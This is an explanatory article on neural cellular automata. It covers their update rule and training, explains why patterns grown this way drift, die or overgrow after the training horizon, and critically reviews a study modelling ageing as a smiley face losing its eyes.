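# Long-run drift and instability in patterns grown by neural cellular automata

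## How a neural cellular automaton grows a pattern

A neural cellular automaton (NCA) is a grid of cells that repeatedly update their states using the same neural network. Each cell's update depends only on its own state and those of its immediate neighbours. Researchers can train the network so that a single live cell, the seed, grows into a chosen picture, such as a lizard or a flower, even though no cell stores a copy of the picture and there is no central controller. A network that grows the picture correctly may still fail to preserve it if the updates continue. NCAs are therefore a small, fully observable example of the wider problem of how a collective can maintain a shared result when its members interact only with their neighbours.

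Neural cellular automata descend from ordinary cellular automata. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* defines these by a lattice of identical cells, a finite set of states, a local neighbourhood for each cell, and a transition rule that every cell applies at each time step. Its opening example is a row of school students, each of whom wears a hat to the next class if exactly one of the two students alongside is wearing one now. If only the middle student starts with a hat, then in the next class the students on either side wear hats and the middle student does not. Over later classes, the hats form an intricate pattern that few people would guess from the rule. Around 1950, John von Neumann designed a far more elaborate automaton, with 29 states per cell, to show that a machine could copy itself. John Conway's Game of Life, from 1970, has only two states per cell.

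Conway and von Neumann wrote their rules by hand. Finding a rule that produces a wanted pattern is hard because there are so many possible rules. A 3 × 3 block of two-state cells has 512 possible configurations, and a rule assigns one of two outcomes to each, so Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *A New Kind of Network?*, count $2^{512}$ possible rules for a grid as simple as the Game of Life. Evolutionary search had some success with small problems. In 2004, J. Miller used it to find a rule that grows a French flag from one cell and repairs it when damaged.

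In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), Alexander Mordvintsev, Ettore Randazzo and Eyvind Niklasson of Google and the biologist Michael Levin of Tufts University used a small neural network as the rule. A slight change in the network's weights slightly changes the pattern, so standard deep learning methods can work out which changes bring the pattern closer to the target. The cell states must also vary smoothly, and Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* describes how Mordvintsev replaced the strict choice between dead and alive with continuous values. Most later work on NCAs starts from this 2020 design, according to *Applications of Neural Cellular Automata* (Lemke, Ihm and colleagues, 2026), which found 396 relevant publications in a literature search up to the end of August 2026.

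### One step of the rule

A cell's state is a list of 16 real numbers, called channels. The first three are the amounts of red, green and blue in the cell's colour. The fourth, alpha, measures aliveness. In the target picture, it equals 1 for every pixel of the figure and 0 for the background. The other twelve are hidden channels, which have no preset meaning or target value but come to serve as memory and signals through training. Mordvintsev and colleagues compare them to the chemical concentrations and electric potentials in living tissue.

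Cells need hidden variables as well as colour to grow a figure. Two cells in different parts of a lizard can be the same green and have identically coloured neighbours, but one may be beside a finished flank while the other has to start a toe, so some other quantity must differ between them. Mordvintsev told Quanta Magazine that the method fails without hidden variables.

An update begins with what the 2020 paper calls perception. Three filters run over the 3 × 3 block around each cell, treating every channel separately. The identity filter returns the cell's own value. Two Sobel filters, a standard tool for finding edges in images, estimate how steeply the channel changes from left to right and from top to bottom. The left-to-right filter has the weights

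$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & +1 \\ -2 & 0 & +2 \\ -1 & 0 & +1 \end{pmatrix}$$

so it adds the right-hand column, subtracts the left-hand column and counts the middle row double. The other filter is the same matrix transposed. Sixteen channels times three filters make 48 numbers. A cell thus never receives its eight neighbours' states one by one, only these summed differences. Mordvintsev and colleagues could have let the network learn its own filters, but chose fixed ones because real cells often have only chemical gradients to guide them.

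When a grid is empty except for one cell with an alpha of 1, the horizontal filter gives +2 on the alpha channel for the cell directly to its left, and the vertical filter gives 0. Both filters give +1 for the cell diagonally above and to the left. The live cell itself gets 0 from both and 1 from the identity filter. Because these values differ, one shared rule can change each cell differently, which is how an asymmetric pattern can begin from a single cell.

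The 48 numbers then pass through a network of two layers. The first layer computes 128 weighted sums and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). The second combines the 128 results into 16 outputs, one for each channel. The first layer has 48 × 128 + 128 parameters and the second has 128 × 16 + 16, counting one constant term per unit, for a total of 8,336 that every cell shares. The cell adds the 16 outputs to its old state. No ReLU follows the second layer, because the outputs must be able to be negative as well as positive. Before training, the second layer's weights are all zero, so the rule leaves every cell's state unchanged.

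Classical automata update every cell at once, which assumes a clock shared by the whole grid. The 2020 model drops that assumption and uses a random update mask, which selects each cell independently with probability 0.5 at each step. The selected cells apply their increments in all 16 channels, and the rest keep their old states. Over 96 steps a cell applies 48 updates on average, with a standard deviation of about five, so neighbouring cells fall out of step. Two rollouts (runs of the rule for a given number of steps) from the same seed will hardly ever go through exactly the same states.

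The living mask is applied last. It sets all 16 channels of a cell to zero unless the cell or one of its eight neighbours has an alpha above 0.1. Cells above this threshold count as mature, while cells below it that touch a mature cell count as growing and may hold a state. The mask is meant to stop empty regions from computing anything, but it also limits how fast the pattern can grow. *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation* (2026) describes how the live region spreads outward from the seed as successive neighbours gain enough alpha. Since a cell can mature only next to a mature cell, the pattern advances by at most one cell per step. A pattern 40 cells across therefore needs about 20 steps from a central seed even if every update goes through. Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026), in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, grew a lizard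 of that size on a 72 × 72 grid in roughly 50 steps.

Zuo, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Where Does Randomness Matter in Neural Cellular Automata?*, condense the whole step into a pair of equations. For a single cell $i$ they come to

$$\tilde{x}(i) = x_t(i) + m_t(i)\, f_\theta\bigl(z_t(i)\bigr)$$

$$x_{t+1}(i) = a_t(i)\,\tilde{a}(i)\,\tilde{x}(i)$$

Here $x_t(i)$ is the list of 16 numbers that cell $i$ holds at step $t$ (with no cell named, $x_t$ is the entire grid), $z_t(i)$ is the cell's 48 filtered numbers, and $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. The update mask $m_t(i)$ is 1 if the cell applies its increments and 0 otherwise. The first line gives a candidate state $\tilde{x}(i)$. The second line applies the living mask twice. The value $a_t(i)$ is 1 if the cell counts as living before the update and 0 otherwise, and $\tilde{a}(i)$ is the same test on the candidate grid. A cell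 keeps its candidate state only if it passes both tests. A grid with no mature cell therefore stays empty forever, because $a_t(i)$ is zero everywhere.

### Training

Each training rollout starts from a grid of zeros with the seed at its centre. The seed's alpha and hidden channels are 1 and its colour channels are 0, so it shows up as a black dot on white. The rule then runs for a random number of steps between 64 and 96, which is long enough to fill a 40 × 40 picture. Mordvintsev and colleagues vary the number because they want the picture to hold over a range of steps and not at one exact moment. At the last step, $T$, the training program compares the four visible channels with the target:

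$$L = \frac{1}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{4}\bigl(x_T(i,c) - p(i,c)\bigr)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of cells and $p(i,c)$ is the target value of channel $c$ at cell $i$. The hidden channels do not enter this error. Neither do the states before step $T$, so the rule is free to take any route to the picture.

Lowering $L$ requires knowing how it responds to each weight, and every weight acts again at every step. The usual solution is backpropagation through time. As IEEE's *Backpropagation through time* explains, the method unrolls the repeated computation into one long network in which the same weights recur at each step. A forward pass runs the rule and stores all the intermediate states. A backward pass then goes from the last step to the first:

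$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial x_{t+1}}{\partial x_t}, \qquad \frac{dL}{d\theta} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial x_{t+1}}{\partial \theta}$$

The left-hand equation carries the error back by one step, and the right-hand one adds up the weights' contributions at every step. Hidden channels get their training signal through this chain, so the signal for a hidden number at step 30 depends on how that number affects the colours at step $T$. An optimiser then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces $L$, and the cycle repeats with a new rollout, typically thousands of times.

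Memory use grows in proportion to the length of the rollout because the computer has to keep every intermediate state until the backward pass reaches it. Computing time also grows in proportion, and these demands are a practical reason for stopping at about 96 steps. Training across several steps is still essential to the approach, and Lemke and colleagues include it in their definition of an NCA. They require the training objective to depend on at least two consecutive applications of the rule, which excludes networks that learn only isolated one-step transitions.

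The procedure works very well when judged by the error it minimises. Zuo and colleagues trained ten models from the seed alone, five to grow a flower and five to grow a heart, for 8,000 optimisation steps with eight rollouts per step. All ten met their criterion for success, a mean squared error below 0.02 at step 96 of a rollout. The median errors were 0.000066 for the flower and 0.000019 for the heart.

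### Reaching the target and staying there

A low error at step 96 describes the grid only at that step. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of rules applied repeatedly, can be used to study what the same rule does to the grid afterwards. A system's state space is the set of all its possible states. Each point in an NCA's state space is the whole grid at one moment, which for a 72 × 72 grid with 16 channels means 82,944 numbers, and a rollout is a path from point to point. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged. An attractor is a state, or a repeating set of states, to which nearby states return. Its basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that end up there.

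Principia Cybernetica's *Attractors*, a 1998 web entry by F. Heylighen, compares this to rain falling on a landscape. The lakes are the attractors, the streams are the paths, and the land that drains into a lake is its basin. Where a drop lands determines which lake it reaches, and near a watershed a small disturbance can send it to a different one. The term "attractor" only describes where typical paths go, as the mathematician John Milnor explains in the lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion*. He recalls that a group of evolutionary biologists objected to the term because it can suggest that an attractor acts on the system.

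Training from the seed requires the pattern to come close to the target between steps 64 and 96. The error has no term for later steps, so training doesn't require the pattern to stay there. Mordvintsev and colleagues make the same distinction between finding a trajectory from the seed to the target and making the target an attractor.

For a grid to stay the same whichever cells the update mask picks, the network has to output zero at every living cell. Even then, the grid is only a fixed point, not necessarily an attractor. A rollout arrives near such a point without landing exactly on it, and the errors that Zuo and colleagues measured are tiny but not zero. Whether the grid stays there therefore depends on how the rule acts on neighbouring states. The grid settles if the rule shrinks small deviations and moves away again if the rule enlarges them.

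Milnor's notes make this precise with two conditions that an attracting state must meet: points that start near the state stay near it, and they converge to it. Neither condition implies the other. Points can converge without staying near, as on a circle of circumference 1 where each step moves the point $\tau$ forward by $\sin^2(\pi\tau)/10$. Only the point 0 stays fixed, and every path converges to it, but a point that starts just past 0 travels around the whole circle and approaches 0 from the other side. The opposite happens under the map $g(x) = x\,(1 - \sin^2(\pi/x))$ on the interval from 0 to 1, with $g(0) = 0$. No step moves a point farther from 0, but the points 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on never move, so some starting points arbitrarily close to 0 never converge to it.

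A further difficulty in an NCA is that many different states match the target picture, which specifies only four of the sixteen numbers in each cell. The finished lizard that Masumori and colleagues studied had about 500 living cells, so some 6,000 hidden numbers could have taken other values without changing the picture at that moment. These numbers still affect the next update. Two grids that look identical at step 96 can therefore develop quite differently afterwards, even though their training error is the same.

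## Why a correctly grown pattern can later fall apart

The first experiment in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* uses only the training procedure described above, in which every rollout starts from the seed. Mordvintsev and colleagues trained several models this way on different emoji and then kept running them after the patterns had formed. The models grew the right pictures, but afterwards some patterns died out, some kept growing, and some stayed almost stable. A few could regrow missing parts, although no training rollout had included damage. The article shows these runs as an animation, without counts, so readers can't tell from it how common each outcome is.

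Zuo and colleagues use fixed thresholds to sort long rollouts into four classes. A rollout is dead if no living cell remains. It is divergent if any number in the grid is infinite or undefined, or has an absolute value above 1,000. A rollout that is neither dead nor divergent is off-target if its mean squared error exceeds 0.15, and retained otherwise.

Death is a separate class because the error alone would not detect it. The flower's target is zero over most of the 72 × 72 grid, so an empty grid has an error of only 0.0597, well below the limit of 0.15. Fading alone therefore can't make a flower off-target. A living grid with an error above 0.15 must have added something the target lacks, such as colour outside the figure.

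The label "retained" is generous for the two seed-trained models that received it at step 4,096. Their errors were about 0.05, more than twice the 0.02 that the same study allows at step 96. One of them was a flower, for which 0.05 is nearly as bad as a blank grid. All the other seed-trained models were off-target by then, but none had died or diverged, and the largest state value in any of their grids was 8.55. A pattern that "keeps growing" therefore probably spreads over more cells while its state values stay moderate. By contrast, growing state values are a known difficulty in NCAs that classify digits, the subject of *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (2020).

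### No constraint after the last training step

The error at step $T$ depends on the network's increments at steps 0 to $T-1$. Since $T$ is never more than 96, increments at step 96 and later do not contribute to any training error or its gradient. The network's outputs at those steps are a by-product of weights trained on earlier states.

Patterns tend to fail gradually because the network is a continuous function. If it barely changes the grid at step 95, it will barely change a very similar grid at step 97. But each small change moves the grid a little farther from the states the network was trained on, and the training error does not penalise this movement.

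*LongForcing* (2026), a paper on models that generate long videos chunk by chunk, gives the limitation a general form. Let $\tau$ be the first step at which the output has drifted past some chosen threshold. Extending a test from $H_1$ steps to $H_2$ steps then exposes exactly the failures that begin in between:

$$\Pr(\tau \le H_2) - \Pr(\tau \le H_1) = \Pr(H_1 < \tau \le H_2)$$

The identity is mathematically trivial, but it shows how much a short training horizon leaves out. With $H_1 = 96$ and $H_2 = 4{,}096$, the right-hand side covers every failure that begins in the last 4,000 steps, and an error computed over 96 steps gives no information about them.

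*Learning spatio-temporal patterns with Neural Cellular Automata* (2023) demonstrates the problem in a single trained NCA that produces a picture of a rooster. An optimisation procedure found large changes to the starting state that left the picture intact at step 96 but damaged its long-term stability. The rule was the same in every run, so the grid at step 96 must already have contained the cause of the later damage, either in the hidden channels or in visible differences too small to matter yet.

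### A one-variable example

A single number is enough to show how a fault can stay almost invisible for 96 steps. Take a grid with one cell and one channel, whose value $x_t$ should equal $p$. At each step the rule adds $f(x_t)$. If $d_t = x_t - p$ is the deviation from the target, then for small deviations

$$d_{t+1} \approx a\,d_t + b, \qquad a = 1 + f'(p), \quad b = f(p)$$

The constant $b$ is the increment the rule produces at the target value, where it should be zero. The factor $a$ determines whether an existing deviation grows or shrinks.

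If $b = 0$ and $a = 1.02$, a deviation of 0.001 grows to $0.001 \times 1.02^{90} \approx 0.006$ after 90 steps and passes 1, the full range of a colour channel, after $\ln 1000 / \ln 1.02 \approx 349$ steps. With $a = 0.98$ instead, it shrinks towards zero. If $a = 1$, deviations neither grow nor shrink by themselves, but a constant error of $b = 0.0005$ per step adds up to 0.048 after 96 steps and 2.05 after 4,096. The table also includes a rule that makes the same constant error but shrinks deviations.

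| What happens at each step | Deviation at step 96 | Its square | Deviation at step 350 | Deviation at step 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 0.001, multiply by 0.98 | 0.00014 | 0.00000002 | below 0.000001 | practically 0 |
| Start at 0.001, multiply by 1.02 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 | 1.02 | too large for the approximation |
| Start at 0, add 0.0005 | 0.048 | 0.0023 | 0.175 | 2.05 |
| Start at 0, multiply by 0.98, add 0.0005 | 0.021 | 0.00046 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

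At step 96 every squared deviation is far below 0.02, the limit that Zuo and colleagues set for a successful reconstruction. Squared error at that step also ranks the rules in the wrong order for long-run stability. The rule that multiplies deviations by 1.02 has a tenth of the squared error of the rule that shrinks them and adds 0.0005, yet under the first rule the value keeps moving away from the target, while under the second it stays within 0.025 of the target forever. A pattern can therefore last even if the increments aren't exactly zero, as long as the rule shrinks deviations fast enough to offset the errors it adds. When $a$ is between 0 and 1, the deviation levels off at $b/(1-a)$.

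The same mismatch appears in real models. Of the ten seed-trained models that Zuo and colleagues followed, the most accurate at step 96 had an error of 0.0000051 at that point and 0.36 at step 4,096. One of the two retained models had been the least accurate of the five heart models at step 96. With so few models, this can't rule out some relation between early and late error, but it does show that a tiny early error doesn't guarantee a small later one.

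The growth factor of 1.02 is also realistic, since small disturbances in these models grew by an average of about 1.7 per cent per step for the flower and 2.3 per cent for the heart. If a disturbance starts at 0.001, any growth factor up to about 1.053 keeps the squared deviation below 0.02 for 96 steps. Training over 96 steps can therefore remove fast instabilities and still leave slow ones. A test at step 4,096 would lower the largest acceptable factor to about 1.0012, but training on rollouts of that length would need about 43 times as much memory, and even slower instabilities would still pass.

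The approximation has limits. A full grid contains many thousands of numbers, so $a$ becomes a matrix, and a deviation can grow along one combination of numbers while it shrinks along others. Once a deviation is large, $f'(p)$ no longer describes how it changes, and the value may settle at a different level or even return to the target. Growth near the target explains how a pattern starts to leave it, but does not determine which of the four outcomes follows. Small disturbances also grew in both of the retained seed-trained models.

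### Changes in the hidden channels

In the one-variable example, the deviation is visible, even if it is small. But a hidden channel can change a lot while the picture stays perfect, because hidden channels have no target values during training.

Suppose a hidden number $h$ starts at 0 and rises by 0.005 per step. It affects the colour only through one unit in the network's first layer, whose weighted sum is $h - 1$. Because of the ReLU, the unit outputs zero until $h$ passes 1, at step 200. At step 96, $h$ is 0.48 and the picture has no error. If the second layer subtracts 0.1 times the unit's output at each step from a visible channel that should equal 1, that channel starts to fall just after step 200 and reaches zero about 64 steps later.

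Training cannot correct this because, as long as the unit outputs zero, a slightly faster or slower rise in $h$ doesn't change the error. The gradient along this path is therefore zero in every training rollout. The example is invented, but the 2020 design contains all its parts.

Measurements confirm that the hidden state can take much longer to settle than the picture. In *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, Kvalsund and Stovold (2026) tracked every number in the grid of an NCA that grows a gecko. The picture was complete by step 60, but the grid as a whole changed a lot during the first 200 steps and kept changing by smaller amounts until about step 1,000. A check of the picture at step 96 would have come about 900 steps before the system reached its long-run behaviour. The continued change did no harm here because the model had received persistence training,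 which rewards a rule for keeping a finished pattern as well as growing it. Training from the seed alone does not provide this protection.

The hidden numbers can keep changing without random updates. Kvalsund and Stovold let every cell update at every step. Masumori and colleagues tried this setting among others and found that hidden numbers still fluctuated after about 1,000 steps, long after the visible lizard had become stable. The fluctuations ranged from around 0.0001 in the least active cells to around 0.01 in the most active.

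Some evidence suggests, however, that the hidden channels can acquire a lasting organisation at about the same time as the picture. *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation in the Developmental Dynamics* (Sato, Masumori and Ikegami, 2026) compared the spatial patterns of the 16 channels in models trained for both persistence and repair. Channels with similar patterns formed groups, which settled between steps 32 and 64 and hardly changed up to step 128. But the study measured similarity by cosine distance, which does not depend on a channel's overall scale. Doubling every value in a channel would not change the result, so this kind of drift could continue without disturbing the groups.

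### Sudden effects of the living mask

The living mask can turn a slow change into an abrupt one because it applies a sharp threshold to alpha. For example, alpha values may slowly decline in a thin part of a figure. While one cell there has an alpha of 0.101, the mask leaves the cells around it unchanged. When that alpha drops to 0.099 and no other mature cell is near, the mask sets all their channels to zero. The cells lose their colour and any information in their hidden channels about their place in the figure.

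Surviving neighbours may be able to rebuild a lost part of the pattern. But once the last mature cell has disappeared, the grid stays empty. Zuo and colleagues call this state absorbing because a system can enter it but never leave. An off-target pattern, by contrast, could in principle return to its target.

The threshold can also cause overgrowth. Cells just outside the figure should have an alpha of 0, but they touch mature cells, so the mask allows them to hold a state. Suppose one of them has an alpha of 0.04 at step 96. Its squared error is 0.0016, which is negligible when averaged over the whole grid. If its alpha rises by 0.0005 per step, it passes 0.1 after another 120 steps. The cell then counts as mature, and the mask stops erasing its outer neighbours. They may mature in turn, and the pattern can spread into empty space by up to one cell per step.

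Stovold (2025) writes in *Identity Increases Stability of Neural Cellular Automata* that patterns grown by NCAs have had stability problems from the outset, and that their natural boundary often breaks down into tumour-like growths. Stovold observed these growths particularly where two patterns were close together, a situation that had not occurred in training.

### Why random rollout lengths do not solve the problem

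Random rollout lengths have become standard practice, which Spitznagel and Keuper describe as temporal regularisation. If $L_T$ is the error at step $T$, training with lengths from 64 to 96 lowers the average over 33 possible last steps:

$$\bar{L} = \frac{1}{33}\sum_{T=64}^{96} L_T$$

Random training lengths do prevent one kind of failure, in which a pattern matches the target only briefly as it passes through. For example, a value that rises from 0 by 1/96 per step reaches a target of 1 at step 96, so it would have no error if every training run lasted 96 steps. But in a run that stops at step 64, the value is only 0.67, and the squared error of 0.11 raises the average loss.

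Random rollout lengths do much less against slow departures. The average still includes no step after 96, and the shorter rollouts give a deviation less time to grow. In the one-variable example with a factor of 1.02, the deviation is 0.0036 at step 64 and 0.0067 at step 96. Their squares, 0.000013 and 0.000045, are both smaller than the typical error of a successfully trained flower model, 0.000066, so such slow growth is hard to distinguish from the picture's ordinary errors. A fixed length of 96 would penalise it slightly more than random lengths do.

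In *Multiclass Boundary Refinement with Neural Cellular Automata*, Meira, Giraldi and dos Santos (2026) trained an NCA to correct the boundaries between regions such as woodland and water on land-cover maps of satellite-style imagery. A separate network supplied the initial map. Training rollouts lasted between 32 and 64 steps. The NCA improved the overlap between predicted and true regions, measured in a narrow band along the boundaries, by a peak of 2.36 percentage points over the initial map between about steps 60 and 72. The improvement then fell to 1.96 points at step 96 and 0.60 at step 128, a loss of about three quarters of the peak gain by twice the longest training length.

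This NCA had no living mask, no random updates and no seed (it started from a complete map), so none of the three can be necessary for the decline. Meira and colleagues attribute the decline to the lack of a sample pool, a store of states that the rule itself has produced and from which later training rollouts start. Without a pool, they note, the rule's behaviour after step 64 is "unconstrained". They ran only their best configuration past the horizon and did not train a version with a pool for comparison, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the decline happens than that a pool would prevent it.

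*TextNCA* (2026) compares training with random and fixed numbers of updates in a language model. Each position in a text acts as a cell, and its neighbourhood is a window of preceding positions. The model has three stages, each with its own weights, and repeats the update several times within each stage. One version always trained with four repeats per stage, and another with two, four or six at random. The paper compares them by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better.

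When trained with random lengths, the model had a perplexity of 108, 101 and 102 at two, four and six repeats. Perplexity rose to 164 at five repeats and 745 at eight, and exceeded 1,000 at ten and even at three, which lies between two of the trained lengths. The fixed-length version reached 119.5 at four repeats and exceeded 1,000 at every other length tested. Training with random lengths thus made more lengths usable, but the model still failed soon after the longest usable length. The comparison with growing pictures is imperfect because *TextNCA* also receives the current step number, and unfamiliar step numbers may explain part of the failure. The most accurate NCA in the study was a separate model trained at a fixed four repeats. It was still making large changes to its states at the last trained step, so it had not reached a steady state that further updates could preserve.

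Some current work therefore combines random rollout lengths with other methods. *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), which trains NCAs on tasks such as Sudoku and mazes, draws rollout lengths at random and adds a sample pool to discourage the rule from collapsing or diverging on longer rollouts.

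## Slow change: patterns that lose parts with age or mutate when copied

In long runs, a pattern can lose an eye or gain a stripe and still be recognisable. An error averaged over the whole grid shows that the pattern has changed, but not how. Researchers have followed such changes in a single pattern left to run for a long time and in patterns that produce offspring.

### A smiley face that loses its eyes

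*Aging as a Loss of Goal-Directedness* (Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin, 2025) used an NCA as a model of biological ageing. The target is a smiley face on a 16 × 16 grid with three types of cell: background, face, and organ (the eyes and mouth). Each cell holds four numbers, one for each type and one for a hidden channel. The cell counts as the type with the largest number.

In this model, unlike the 2020 design, the picture fills the whole grid, so it cannot spread into empty space. Instead of a seed, the model has separate starting values for each of the 256 cells, and an evolutionary algorithm searches for these values together with the network's weights. Another difference is that the network processes each neighbour's state separately and then averages the results. A cell therefore can't tell which neighbour a signal came from, as *Evolutionary Implications of Self-Assembling Cybernetic Materials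 with Collective Problem-Solving Intelligence* (Hartl, Risi and Levin, 2024) explains for the same architecture. As in the 2020 design, a cell adds the network's output to its old state, but here the output is limited to between −1 and 1, and each step also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.125. The program then clips state values to the range −3 to 3.

The evolutionary algorithm needs no gradients. It generates many candidate rules, scores the picture that each one grows, and draws the next generation of candidates from around the best. The score after 35 steps is

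$$r = (2n_G - 256) + r_T\,n_T - r_S\,n_S$$

Here $n_G$ is the number of cells of the right type at step 35, $n_T$ is the number of steps at which the whole face is correct, and $n_S$ is the number of steps in which no cell changes type. The weight $r_T$ sets the reward for holding the face, and $r_S$ sets the penalty for steps without change. A score of 256 counts as a solution.

The best rule completes the face after about 20 steps and holds it until step 35. Pio-Lopez and colleagues then ran this rule 50 times for 1,500 steps each, about 43 times as long as the period selection covered. The score fell gradually, mainly because the face lost organs. In two of the runs they describe in detail, one eye disappeared between steps 600 and 700 and the other was gone by about step 900, but the mouth lasted. Another run lost its mouth as well, and one kept an approximate smiley face exceptionally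 long. The round outline survived.

The averaging step may explain why the eyes disappear first. In a two-by-two block of organ cells, each cell has three neighbours of its own type and five of another. A cell inside a large region has eight neighbours of its own type, all of which support its current state. Pio-Lopez and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they note that the mouth, which takes up a substantial part of the face, is much more stable than the eyes.

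### Four ways to speed up the decline

Pio-Lopez and colleagues then damaged the system in four ways, each worsening over 1,000 steps. The table shows when the face collapsed and how far the damage had progressed by then.

| Damage | Collapse | Level of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Noise rises steadily from 0 to 1 | Steps 380 to 400 | Noise of about 0.4, three times the usual level |
| Cells carry out fewer and fewer of their updates | About step 800 | About 1 update in 110 |
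| Connections between neighbours close permanently, one after another | About step 500 | Half of all connections closed |
| Every weight in the network receives a small random error at each step | No common point | Total error with a standard deviation of 0.32 by step 1,000 |

The figure of 1 update in 110 follows from the schedule, in which the chance that a cell acts at step $t$ is $\sin^4\bigl(\tfrac{\pi}{2}(1 - t/1000)\bigr)$. At step 700, cells still carried out about 4 per cent of their updates, and the face had not yet collapsed. The later collapse is what one would expect from uncorrected noise. Without updates, a random error of 0.125 per step grows to about $0.125 \times \sqrt{100} = 1.25$ after 100 steps, which is large on a scale from −3 to 3.

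Damaging the weights had the most varied results. Some runs lost the face early and others declined to a score of around 100, but most kept a good face for all 1,000 steps. All cells received the same altered weights, so the experiment did not test what happens when cells follow different rules.

### Restoring lost organs

In another experiment, a program outside the NCA checked each organ at every step. Whenever fewer than 60 per cent of an organ's cells had the right type, the program returned cells to their starting values, erased the private memory of their networks, and then left the organ alone for at least 25 steps. Pio-Lopez and colleagues tested each version of the procedure in ten runs of 1,000 steps.

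Resetting a whole organ improved the score only slightly over no treatment, and the organ kept dissolving and needed another reset about every 25 steps. Resetting only the cells of the wrong type worked much better, keeping the face stable for the whole run with about 5 to 15 interventions. When the program also monitored and corrected the cells around the eyes, the average fell to 5 or 6 interventions, and some runs needed only one or two.

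Pio-Lopez and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the tissue retains a memory of its lost organs. They base this partly on active information storage, a measure of how much a cell's past states help to predict its next one. In every run, this measure was high at step 800 where the eyes had been. But they also explain that it is low wherever cells don't change. The high values could therefore mean only that the cells in these places still fluctuate in a partly predictable way, which would be a trace of the eyes but not a stored description of them.

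The restorations do not prove that there is a memory either, because the program uses outside information. It finds the wrong cells by comparing them with the target, and it gives them starting values that evolution selected for their exact positions. The experiment does show that a few corrections can keep a decaying pattern intact for hundreds of steps, but making them requires access to the target, which the rule does not have.

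### Does the face decay because it has reached its goal?

Pio-Lopez and colleagues conclude from the simulations that ageing originates in the loss of a shared goal. They regard a growing body as a collective of cells that pursues a goal, its adult form. Once the cells have reached it, they have nothing left to pursue together, and the collective gradually disintegrates. On this view, ageing can occur without damage or a genetic programme that causes it, although noise and damage speed it up.

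A simpler explanation is that the score covered only the first 35 steps, so selection had no influence on what the rule does to the grid later. Training by gradient descent leaves the same gap in seed-trained models after step 96. Pio-Lopez and colleagues write that behaviour long after step 35 is "not subject to selection" and may be ill-defined. A summary by the John Templeton Foundation, which supported the research, likewise attributes the decay to organisms being optimised for development and not for persistence.

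Some of the paper's own results are hard to reconcile with a loss of goal-directedness. The rule and its weights do not change at step 35, and the cells receive no information about their age or the score, so they cannot detect that the face is finished. They also keep correcting errors long afterwards. The face collapsed when updates became very rare, and also when half of the connections had closed. Blocking updates would have made little difference if they had stopped serving the pattern after development. Until the collapse, the cells were evidently maintaining the face against noise, though not well enough to preserve the eyes indefinitely.

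Hartl and colleagues had already found that decay after development varies from rule to rule. They evolved rules that produce an 8 × 8 Czech flag in 25 steps, then ran them for 100. When a rule left the cells inactive and the starting values encoded the flag, noise gradually destroyed it. Some rules with active cells, evolved under noise, kept the flag for an exceptionally long time, even at noise levels they had not encountered during evolution. Like the smiley face, these collectives had reached their goal and had no new one. But 100 steps is only four times the selection period, so the runs could have missed slower decay.

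#### The role of noise

The paper's abstract states that ageing appears "even without noise". The baseline runs do not test this, because they add no extra noise but still include the usual noise of 0.125 throughout. In the experiment with rising noise, the level starts at zero but passes 0.125 at step 125, long before the eyes usually disappear.

All 50 baseline runs used the same weights and starting values, and every cell updated at every step. In the model as the paper describes it, only noise could differ between runs. Noise must therefore have determined which eye disappeared and when, although the rule might still lose its eyes without noise.

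Selection could easily miss this kind of failure. Suppose noise gives an eye a 1 in 700 chance of disappearing permanently at each step. The eye then lasts 700 steps on average, but the chance of losing it between step 20, when the face is complete, and step 35 is only about 2 per cent. A rule with this weakness would get almost the same average score as a perfectly stable one.

#### The penalty for standing still

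The decay may be partly a product of the scoring. If the term $-r_S\,n_S$ takes points from a finished face for every step at which it doesn't change, evolution might favour rules that keep changing the face.

The 2024 study suggests that the penalty works differently. Hartl and colleagues describe it there as a deduction for stagnating on a suboptimal pattern, and they typically set $r_T$ to 0.25 and $r_S$ to 0.5. The highest possible score they give for the flag is 70.25, which equals 64 correct cells plus 0.25 for each of the 25 steps. A flag that is correct throughout never changes, but the penalty evidently did not apply to it, since 24 still steps would have deducted 12 points. If the smiley face was scored in the same way, selection slightly rewarded holding the correct face, though only up to step 35. The 2025 paper describes the penalty more broadly, as a discount for static behaviour.

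The penalty also makes the long-run scores harder to interpret. After successful restoration, the score levelled off at about 200 instead of 256, which Pio-Lopez and colleagues attribute to the accumulated penalty. But a penalty that accumulated at every still step would keep lowering the score, so it does not readily explain a constant value. Some of the missing points may come from wrong cells. Without a penalty, a score of 200 would mean that 28 of the 256 cells had the wrong type. The pictures of the grid clearly show the loss of the eyes, but the falling curve does not measure damage alone.

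#### The authors' later work

Two later texts develop the theory. In *Multi-Scale Longevity*, Pio-Lopez and Levin (2026) divide theories of ageing into those based on damage and those based on a genetic or evolutionary programme, then add a third type based on the loss of goal-directedness. They call the decay in the simulations an emergent effect that no low-level component of the model drives, and compare it with the way people become unsettled after achieving a goal if they have no new one. In *Theories of Aging*, Pio-Lopez, Jawanda and Levin (2026) include the idea in a wider review of the field. In their model, cells with no goal left after development can fall out of alignment with one another even without damage.

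*Multi-Scale Longevity* also cites biological evidence, such as the rise of cancer with age and changes in which genes are active in ageing tissues. This evidence may well be relevant to ageing in animals, but it does not show why the smiley face decays. The chapter also criticizes cellular automata as models of biology. It contrasts living tissue, which reduces its deviation from a stored target state, with automata that follow local rules without any goal. The smiley-face rule is closer to the automata, since it has no separate record of the face that a cell could use to calculate an error.

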